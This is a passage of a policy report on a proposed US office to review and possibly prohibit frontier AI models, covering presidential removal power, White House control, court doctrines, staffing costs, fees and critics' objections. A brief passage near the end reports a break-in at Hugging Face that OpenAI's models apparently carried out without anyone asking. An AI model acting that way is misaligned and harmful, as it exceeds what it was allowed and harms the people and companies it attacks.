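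The head of the office could lose the job over a policy disagreement under either the 2024 Senate bill, which requires Senate confirmation, or the July FRONTIER Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary alone choose the head.

For ninety years Congress could also create a commission whose members the President could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

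The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing in federal court. An AI office that wrote binding rules and prohibited models would have executive power too. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose leaders the President could now dismiss.

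The main exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her post during her lawsuit. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the majority saw the Fed as following the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control. Defenders of an AI commission could hardly cite a similar precedent.

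The Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers," who work under a department head or another senior official, from removal. It had twice allowed limits on removing some of these officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But more recent cases confined that exception to officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, so it would not cover an official who could keep a major company's main product off the market.

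A more promising possibility relies on the opinion's passage about powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case treated as help for Congress in writing laws. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a board that only tested models and published the results, while Commerce decided whether to prohibit the models. This division would resemble the one between the NTSB's investigators and the FAA. But the Court did not rule on such a board, and the protection would be harder to defend if the board could force developers to hand over their models.

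### White House control over rules and money

The President can also influence an agency without firing anyone. Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, February 2025), extended several controls to the independent agencies. Each must have a White House liaison and send important regulations to the White House's regulatory review office before publishing them. The White House budget office can stop them from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

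An office inside Commerce would face White House review of its rules in any case. This review can take 90 days or more, a large part of the one year that the 2024 Senate bill allows for designing the evaluation. The review covers only regulations, but another part of the order could affect decisions about individual models because it makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on every executive branch employee. The White House could therefore decide what "insufficiently mitigated" means, and the office's staff would have to apply that reading unless a court rejected it.

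A later President could revoke the order. The *Slaughter* ruling rests on the Constitution, so Congress can't reverse it with an ordinary law.

### CAISSI's ties to the White House

No statute protects the testing center, and its chain of command has already shifted. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce.

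In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who asked not to be named. Critics feared that the White House might have findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

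The center had stopped publishing its assessments by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The timing doesn't prove the White House was responsible. If Reuters' account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved since about April, and the center still published assessments in May and July. But those assessments covered Chinese models, so they are weak evidence of whether the White House would let the center publish an embarrassing result about an American one.

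There is a fairly good case for putting a center that can't block anything itself close to the White House. Its warnings matter only if someone with power acts on them, and a White House official can call the NSA or the Commerce Secretary the same day. An office that could prohibit models wouldn't need that help, and it would face more pressure, because a developer that failed the evaluation could ask the White House to overrule the result.

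### What can a statute still protect?

Congress can't guarantee the head of the office a job, but it can make interference slower and more visible.

| Protection | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Let senators question and reject a nominee | The President can leave an acting official in charge |
| Fixed term | Require a new Senate vote every few years | The President can dismiss the official early |
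| Required qualifications | Rule out nominees without technical experience | An acting official may not have to meet them |
| Duty to publish | Make withholding a result illegal | Officials can still soften the wording |
| Reports to Congress | Get findings to lawmakers of both parties | Presidents object to reports they can't review first |
| Inspector general | Investigate complaints that officials changed findings | The President can dismiss the inspector general |

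These weaknesses have already caused problems. CAISI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. His predecessor lasted only days. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to have experience in emergency management. In 2025 an official without that experience ran the agency by performing the administrator's duties without holding the title. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

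A duty to publish is probably the most useful protection, because it still works when the head of the office is new, temporary or afraid of being fired. The statute could require the office to publish its test results and the staff's recommendation within 30 days of each decision, and to send any classified part to the relevant committees of Congress. An Under Secretary who overruled the staff would have to explain why. The FDA's advisers voted on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in public, so people could see when the agency went against their advice. The annual report in the 2024 Senate bill wouldn't have to include any of these disclosures.

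To prevent one-party control, Congress could also require more than a bare majority for a commission's decisions, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. Suppose no party may hold more than three of a commission's five seats, and prohibiting a model takes four votes. At least one member from outside the largest party would then have to agree. But if the President fired the two members from outside that party, as he fired the FTC's Democrats, only three votes would remain and the commission couldn't prohibit anything. If the law instead required four votes to approve a model, the same dismissals would halt every release.

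### How explicit must the law be?

A developer could sue over a decision that went against it, and would probably argue first that Congress never gave the office the power it had used. Judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

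This makes the drafting gaps in the 2024 Senate bill more serious. A judge might decide that the office can't demand the model itself or impose a waiting period. The judge could still find the office's view of its powers persuasive, but that view would have no special weight.

Congress can solve most of this problem with explicit wording. *Loper Bright* still allows a law to delegate discretion to an agency, as a passage reproduced in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron* confirms. The statute could state that the Under Secretary determines, under published criteria, whether a developer has sufficiently reduced a model's risks. A judge would then ask whether the office stayed within its authority and gave sensible reasons, instead of deciding afresh whether the model was safe. McCarter & English's *The Loper Decision* concludes that the ruling changes little if Congress authorizes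 agencies carefully.

New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* goes further and recommends that Congress pass a law restoring part of the deference courts gave agencies under *Chevron*. That would be a much bigger political fight than creating a single office, and the office wouldn't need such a law if its own statute were well drafted.

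The major questions doctrine is a related obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation* says "nobody knows" whether a new commission's important decisions would survive a challenge under the doctrine, because the Court has been vague about what counts as a major question.

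A more recent case suggests the danger of relying on general wording in a statute. In February 2026 six justices of the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law allowing the President to "regulate" imports didn't let him impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The six disagreed sharply about what part the major questions doctrine should play, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

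The same reasoning threatens improvised controls, such as the June export-control letter to Anthropic, much more than it threatens a new statute. A law that expressly let an office prohibit frontier models because of CBRN and cyber risks would supply the authorization the doctrine requires. The office would be vulnerable to the same challenge if it later stretched that law to cover political bias or job losses.

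Congress could also make the office's mandate too broad. If the law only told the office to keep AI safe, a developer could argue that it lacked the "intelligible principle" that courts require. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave this argument some support in *Slaughter*, suggesting that courts might need to reconsider broad grants of power now that the President controls the agencies holding them. The safest course is for Congress to name the risks and set the standard itself, and leave the tests to the office.

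### Are models protected speech?

A First Amendment challenge is the hardest to predict. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has urged people to look for the best test cases, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model.

The main precedent on code comes from the 1990s. The State Department had refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. A federal district court held that source code is speech because people use it to communicate ideas, much as they use musical notation. It also held that requiring a license was unconstitutional. The precedent is limited because an appeals ruling in Bernstein's favor was later withdrawn and the case ended without a final ruling from a higher court.

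Model weights are a weaker candidate for First Amendment protection than source code, because a programmer can read a program like Bernstein's to learn how it works, but nobody reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them. One Lawfare article argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another warns lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating, because different parts may have different protection.

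A model's answers look more like speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that they still aren't best understood as anyone's protected speech, and that lawmakers therefore have considerable but not unlimited room for safety rules. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues the opposite, and that states have little room to regulate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, takes a middle position, that algorithms or outputs may have some protection but that this doesn't rule out regulation.

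An office could survive even if the courts held that the First Amendment protects models, because preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason to regulate as a government can have. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. But if a judge would block a magazine article to prevent mass deaths, blocking a model that gives a novice working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon should be easier to defend.

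The office's procedures would matter as much as its reasons. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that the government must decide quickly, provide prompt access to a judge, and bear the burden of proof. The Court has been more lenient with permit systems that don't depend on content, but an office that read a model's answers about nerve agents would struggle to qualify for that leniency.

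The 2024 Senate bill would fare poorly under the *Freedman* standard. Its reviews and appeals could last 280 days, and it doesn't specify when a developer may go to court or who bears the burden of proof. Congress could let the developer go to court as soon as the office prohibits a model, and could require a ruling within weeks. The developer would still have to produce test results during the review, but the government would have to prove its case in court. The power to impose conditions would also help, because a judge is likely to ask why the office banned a model when limiting sales to vetted customers would have been enough.

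Officials can violate the First Amendment by using a valid law to punish a critic. Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon did this to Anthropic, and their group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made the same argument in a court brief. An AI office could better defend itself against such a claim if it published its criteria, applied them to every developer, and gave written reasons for each decision.

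### Could developers refuse to reveal trade secrets?

A review would require developers to reveal training methods, test results and perhaps model weights, which are worth a great deal to competitors. Developers could argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled on Monsanto's objection to the EPA's use and disclosure of the company's pesticide data. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a secret it had promised to keep. But a company that submits data knowing the law allows disclosure has no such claim. An AI statute should therefore list in advance what the office will publish, such as test scores, and what it will keep secret, such as training methods.

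Developers might reply that Monsanto received a government permit in exchange for its data, while anyone can currently release a model without one. A 2015 case about raisins gives this reply some support. The Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop, and it distinguished raisins from pesticides because they are "a healthy snack". The office would have to convince a judge that a frontier model is more like a pesticide. Its case would be strongest for models that had already shown dangerous abilities in tests.

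If a model's weights leaked, a lawsuit could not repair all the damage. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but prosecuting an official wouldn't recover stolen weights. So the office should test models on the developer's own servers or in a secure government laboratory, and shouldn't keep a copy of the weights afterward.

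## Who would work there, and who would pay?

Hiring reviewers would be harder than funding the office, because AI companies pay people with the necessary skills several times a federal salary. By a rough estimate, testing every new frontier model and examining the dozen most worrying in depth would take about 45 reviewers and $22 million a year, not counting computing power, inspectors and competitive pay. Congress could raise that money through taxes or fees on developers.

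### The skills a review needs

Machine learning engineers would set up and run the tests. Biologists and chemists would judge whether the model's answers about a pathogen or a nerve agent would work. Cybersecurity specialists would attack the model's safeguards and check the developer's defenses against theft. The office would also need weapons physicists from the national laboratories for the nuclear questions.

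The office would also need lawyers to prepare decisions that developers may challenge in court, and inspectors to examine test environments and company records. The FAA's safety organization employed 7,477 people in January, and inspectors and engineers hold 64 percent of its jobs funded by the agency's operations budget, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026).

The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 requires expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and lets the Under Secretary add other fields. It doesn't mention chemistry, even though the office would have to assess chemical weapons risks. The Under Secretary must have experience in national security but isn't required to have experience in AI.

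One of the bill's two ways around slow federal hiring would let the Under Secretary appoint up to 50 people outside the civil service rules and set their pay freely. The same clause would let the Under Secretary dismiss them without the usual protections, so a reviewer who recommended blocking a well-connected company's model could easily lose the job. Congress could keep the freedom over hiring and pay but restore the protections against dismissal.

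Second, the office would borrow staff from eight other agencies. Someone from the National Nuclear Security Administration or the NSA would probably arrive with a security clearance and knowledge that no outside recruit has. But the lending agency would choose whom to send, and the minimum loan of one year would cover only about four consecutive 90-day reviews.

### Budgets in the bills and at existing agencies

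The Senate bill authorizes $50 million without specifying any years, so read literally, it authorizes a single sum rather than an annual budget. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, that draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce testing center in fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

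The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, authorizes no money and grants no special hiring power. The Under Secretary could charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of handling their disclosure statements. The fee wouldn't pay for licensing the private verifiers or reading their reports.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The latest figures for the older regulators are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* and, for the FAA's certification budget, the *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* to Congress from AIA, an aerospace trade group.

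| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Share paid by fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | – | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| NRC | $971.5 million | 1,582 full-time equivalents working directly on its mission | 84% |
| FDA drug center | $2.23 billion | 5,813 full-time equivalents | 78% |
| FAA Aircraft Certification Service | $379.2 million | Part of the 7,477-person safety organization | No fee for domestic certification |

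The three older regulators oversee many more products than an AI office would, so their size is a poor guide to how large the office would need to be. Their records are more useful for estimating the cost of an hour of expert review.

### How many reviewers?

The number of reviewers depends on the number of reviews, the people assigned to each and the weeks each one takes:

reviewers = (reviews per year × people per review × weeks per review) ÷ 37

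The 37 is the number of 40-hour weeks a reviewer can spend on reviews each year. It is based on NRC staff, who average 1,481 hours of direct work a year after leave, training and administration.

Suppose a full review takes eight people the whole 90 days (about 13 weeks), or 104 person-weeks. METR's team spent about 28 person-weeks on a single question at Anthropic, so a full review could examine almost four questions in similar depth. Suppose also that a quick test takes three people two weeks, and that developers release 68 new frontier models a year, as Epoch AI's median projection implies. The NRC's standard charge of $337 an hour, which includes support staff and overhead, gives a rough cost.

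| Policy | Person-weeks a year | Reviewers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of 12 models, no others tested | 1,248 | 34 | $17 million |
| Quick test of all 68, full review of 12 | 1,656 | 45 | $22 million |
| Full review of all 68 | 7,072 | 191 | $95 million |

The middle policy matches the decision rule proposed earlier, under which the office closely examines only models with worrying test scores. It would use 45 of the Senate bill's 50 special hires. The office would need other staff to write regulations, inspect developers, and administer the bill's rules for data centers and chip sellers.

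Reviews also wouldn't arrive evenly, because developers often release models within weeks of each other. Twelve full reviews a year would mean an average of three open at a time, but six at once would occupy 48 people, and a cybersecurity specialist couldn't fill in for a biologist. Each additional full review would cost about $1.4 million at the NRC's rate, so the estimate depends most on how many models fail the quick test.

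At the same rate, CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 20 reviewers. The NRC's annual fees for two nuclear reactors total more than that budget.

### How the NRC recovers its costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must by law recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for certain work such as general homeland security. It must collect $818.8 million for fiscal year 2026.

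About $188 million of this comes from service fees, which a company pays for work on its own application or inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the hourly rate by dividing $788.9 million in salaries, support and overhead by 2.34 million hours of direct work. The rate rose by almost 6 percent in 2026, mainly because employees had left and the agency had fewer hours over which to spread its overhead. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay only $154 an hour, because Congress removed the overhead from their rate. From August 17, 2026, fixed caps also limit the service fees for many reviews.

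The other $631 million comes from annual fees. The NRC splits the $527.6 million it needs from operating power reactors equally among the 95 of them, charging each $5.554 million. If one closed and the agency's costs stayed the same, the other 94 would each owe about $59,000 more. The agency therefore has little financial reason to keep an unsafe plant open.

The companies pay for the staff's work but have no say in the outcome. An applicant pays for the staff's hours whether the agency approves or rejects the reactor.

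### What drug companies buy with their fees

For fiscal year 2027, drug companies pay the FDA $4,600,753 for each application with clinical data and an annual fee of $416,857 for each eligible product on the market, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. A formula in the law determines the total to be raised, and the agency sets the rates so that 80 percent comes from product fees and 20 percent from application fees.

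The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* says that user fees are "not a fee for service". They go into a common pool, which paid 77 percent of the $1.76 billion cost of the drug review program in fiscal year 2025. The agency waives the application fee for a small company's first drug and for many rare-disease treatments. It charged no fee for about 43 percent of that year's applications, measured in full-application equivalents. An AI office could use a similar waiver to protect startups.

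Drug companies, unlike the NRC's applicants, also help set the agency's goals. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate those goals, including target dates for reviews. Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Fees now cover a much larger share of the program's costs than the 7 percent they covered in 1993, so the FDA has much more to lose from a failed renewal.

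The next agreement is due in Congress by January 15, 2027, and the current law expires that September. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA could no longer collect the fees. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group that wants the renewal, says that in past cycles layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers because the deadline was approaching. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the agency had enough reserves to last about 11.5 weeks.

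Congress has tried to keep fees from completely replacing public money. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews. In fiscal year 2025, the minimum was about $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee more reviewers. The FDA's drug center created four reviewer positions to handle a growing workload and had filled only one by the end of that year.

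### Would fees make the office dependent on developers?

If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, about 0.04 percent of OpenAI's current annual revenue. The companies could easily afford this, so the worry is that funding the office would give them influence over it.

The Congressional Research Service notes critics' concern that relying on fees could affect the impartiality of the FDA's scientists. An AI office would depend more on each company that paid. The FDA collected its annual fee on nearly 2,800 drug products in fiscal year 2025, so losing a few would barely reduce its income. If one of five AI developers stopped training frontier models, the office would lose a fifth of its income or have to raise the others' bills from $20 million to $25 million. If the fee law had to be renewed every five years, the developers could also use each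 renewal to bargain for faster or narrower reviews.

Funding the office through taxes wouldn't guarantee its independence either. The FAA charges American manufacturers nothing to certify a plane, and it still deferred to Boeing on the 737 MAX. The Kemeny commission found a promotional attitude at the NRC in 1979, more than a decade before Congress made the agency recover nearly all its costs through fees. CAISI takes no fees, but its small budget depends entirely on politicians who may not want its findings.

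How the fee is designed probably matters more than whether there is one. Congress could charge each developer a yearly amount based on its AI spending, owed whether or not the office approved its models. Charging only for approved models would be the worst choice, because the office would lose money each time it prohibited one. Congress should also put the fee in permanent law, provide a minimum level of funding from taxes, and let the office keep several months' expenses in reserve. Review deadlines should be set in the statute, so that developers can lobby over them in public but can't use their fees to bargain for them.

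### Competing with AI companies for staff

The pay limit for most federal workers is a little under $200,000. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice that limit, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The office would therefore be competing with offers of about $400,000 for new PhDs and about $1 million or more for senior researchers.

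The Senate bill would let the Under Secretary match such offers, but its authorization would not cover them for long. Fifty people at $400,000 would cost $20 million a year in salaries alone, and fifty at $1 million would use up the whole authorization in a year. Paying staff more than the President's salary of $400,000 would also be politically difficult.

Britain has recruited good people for much less. In August 2026, its AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, with a salary of £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure, somewhat under $200,000, combines £74,605 in base pay with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also offers access to unreleased models and a chance to influence government policy. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

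The British example suggests that at least some people will accept much lower pay to do interesting work. It is weaker evidence about the most sought-after engineers, and salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco. A sensible compromise would be to pay most reviewers near the normal federal limit and save the highest salaries for a few people whose skills the office can't get otherwise.

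The Federation of American Scientists suggests avoiding federal pay rules by creating a research center that the government funds but a private organization runs. One such center, the Software Engineering Institute, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person for all expenses. A center with the same budget per person couldn't match AI companies' pay. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. The center could run tests for the office, but federal officials would still have to decide whether to prohibit a model.

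### Shares and job offers

Many experienced AI researchers own shares in the companies they have worked for. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a case that affects their financial interests, and the Senate bill's exemption from civil service rules wouldn't change that. The rule would be especially restrictive at an AI office because blocking one developer's model could help its few competitors. A reviewer with OpenAI shares might therefore have to stay out of Anthropic's case as well.

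The simplest solution is to make reviewers sell their shares before they start. Officials who must sell can usually postpone the capital gains tax, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell without the company's permission. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on a former employer's cases for a year, so an office that recruited heavily from one developer could run short of people to review that developer's models.

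Reviewers who hope to leave for a job at a developer also have a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Federal employees must withdraw from a company's case once they start negotiating for a job with it, and after leaving government they may never represent the company before the government on a specific case they handled. But a former reviewer can still join a developer and advise it internally.

Congress could bar reviewers from working for any frontier developer for a year after they leave. This would discourage some applicants, because there are few frontier developers to work for, but the office could reduce the effect by paying former reviewers part of their salary during that year. A much longer ban would probably do more harm than good, because it would deter people who have built these models and know best where the models' weaknesses are likely to be.

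### Security clearances and computing power

Reviewers who handle nuclear weapons details or the NSA's classified cyber tests would need security clearances. Background checks can take months, and American clearances normally require citizenship, which would exclude many of the industry's foreign researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute can consider applicants of any nationality for some jobs, although the one it advertised in August requires a clearance and normally five years' residence in the UK.

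People without security clearances could run the general tests and try to get around the models' safeguards, while a smaller group with clearances handled the weapons questions. Staff on loan from other agencies would be most useful in the smaller group, particularly in the office's first year, when new recruits would still be waiting for clearances.

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but the Federation of American Scientists expects testing to cost millions of dollars a year. A developer could supply the computing power for its own hosted model, though the office would need a way to keep the developer from recording secret test questions. The office could test models with downloadable weights on its own machines.

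The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. The Senate bill gives the American office no similar access. The Energy Department's supercomputers are the obvious source, but the bill only requires the department to lend the office an employee, so Congress would need to add a right to use the machines.

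## What is the case against a review office?

Critics say a review office would shield large AI companies from competition, delay useful models and give presidents power over businesses they dislike. The objections about open models and presidential power are the hardest to answer. But the alternatives critics prefer, such as lawsuits and disclosure laws, work mostly after something has gone wrong, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

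In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, then argued for regulating the most capable models because a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly. But they thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of that time.

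### Would licensing protect large developers?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, while a handful of licensed companies would gain even more power. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They expected licensing to provide a delay of a few years at most as training got cheaper.

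The claim that licensing would give large companies more power is somewhat at odds with the claim that the government can't stop unlicensed developers, because those developers would still compete with the licensed companies. Both claims can be true only if honest startups obey the law and dangerous developers don't. That is possible, but it would limit how much power the large companies gain.

Medicine offers some evidence that approval rules favor established companies. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market and a study in which new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) adds that licensed companies would have to standardize their products, leaving them fewer ways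 to compete.

Supporters reply that only rich companies would need a review. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, so a review costing $1.4 million would add about 1 percent. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed subsidies for smaller developers.

The wait would hurt a small company more than the fee would. A large developer can sell its older models during a 90-day review, but a startup with only one product would have to pay its staff while earning nothing. Startups that build on someone else's model would also suffer if the law counted them as developers, as the 2024 Senate bill might.

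A review office could affect open models the most. An office that gave no credit for removable safeguards would hold them to a stricter standard than hosted ones, and would probably block some that researchers and small businesses want. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of all kinds, led a letter in support of open-weight models, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Guha and colleagues argue that openness also improves security: OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically tests open-source software, has found more than 30,000 problems. However, fixing a flaw in an open model doesn't fix the copies attackers already have.

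### Would reviews delay useful models and help China?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes the economic case in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written shortly before he joined OpenAI. A developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 2 percent, a 90-day wait would cost the company about $250 million in sales.

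Ball also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards work. A delay can hurt the public too, as economists have argued about drugs. It could leave hospitals and banks without a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

The office could avoid much of that last drawback by letting vetted defenders use a model during its review. The 2024 Senate bill counts any access outside the company as deployment, so Congress would need to add an exception. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily with Mythos. AEI cites this as proof that no government mandate was necessary, but one company acting responsibly once doesn't prove that.

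One objection is that American developers would have to wait for permission while Chinese developers gave their models away. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The Chinese models gained this share largely because they were cheap and open, at a time when the United States had no review office.

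A review would delay sales more than research, because a developer can train its next model while the office examines the last one. CAISI estimated in May that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. A 90-day review would use up three months of that lead, but two prohibitions and an appeal could take 280 days, which is longer than the whole lead.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) replies that countries are competing for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse, so managing risk well can be an advantage. That is plausible, especially if customers abroad value safety, but nobody has measured the advantage.

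### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Kapoor and Narayanan saw the 2023 campaign for licensing as regulatory capture in itself, because AI companies could use their official status to dismiss critics as uninformed. Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although their employers didn't necessarily endorse the paper. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of capture and warned that a regulator without enough experts would depend on the industry for information. Their remedies included independent experts, rotating officials between jobs within the agency, and a waiting period before officials could join a company they had regulated.

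The government is short of experts. Ball wrote in June 2026 that he knew of nobody in the Trump administration with experience at a frontier developer. He also reported that the staff of the Commerce testing center had been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

The FAA's treatment of Boeing shows that regulatory capture can be deadly, but it is a poor argument for having no regulator, because companies would then judge their own products without even a weak check. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the July FRONTIER Act for letting developers do their own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk model.

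OpenAI has also stopped making licensing its main request. *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) says that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would turn state safety laws into federal law and then preempt the states, strengthen the Commerce testing center, and prepare the country for attacks. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wants licensing to keep out rivals. But a company can also capture policy by lobbying for mild rules, and preemption would protect OpenAI from stricter state laws.

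### Is the model the wrong thing to regulate?

One argument against a review office is that the law should punish people who do harm and protect likely targets, rather than restrict a tool with many good uses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed people for years. The government let anyone use it, and defenders adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan would fund more security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

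They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export-control letter to Anthropic did at least the last two. A review office created by Congress would do the first two but not the third, so by their test it would be less extraordinary than what the government has already done.

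The evidence on biology partly supports the critics. In a widely reported 2023 exercise, chatbots told students how someone might start a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. In a 2025 laboratory trial by Hong's team, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Neither result covers the models of late 2026. Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry, because a model can carry out much of the work itself.

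Punishing misuse also wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack the company, and there was no malicious customer to prosecute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would cover how a developer runs its tests and uses its unreleased models, which a review at release would miss.

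Both sides want many of the same defenses. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA companies to screen their orders, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree mainly about whether the government should be able to forbid a release.

### Would a veto give presidents too much power?

A president who controls model releases could punish a critic, reward a friend or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. People on both the right and the left worry about this. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an FDA for AI to bring political favoritism and retaliation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical president secretly giving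 one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

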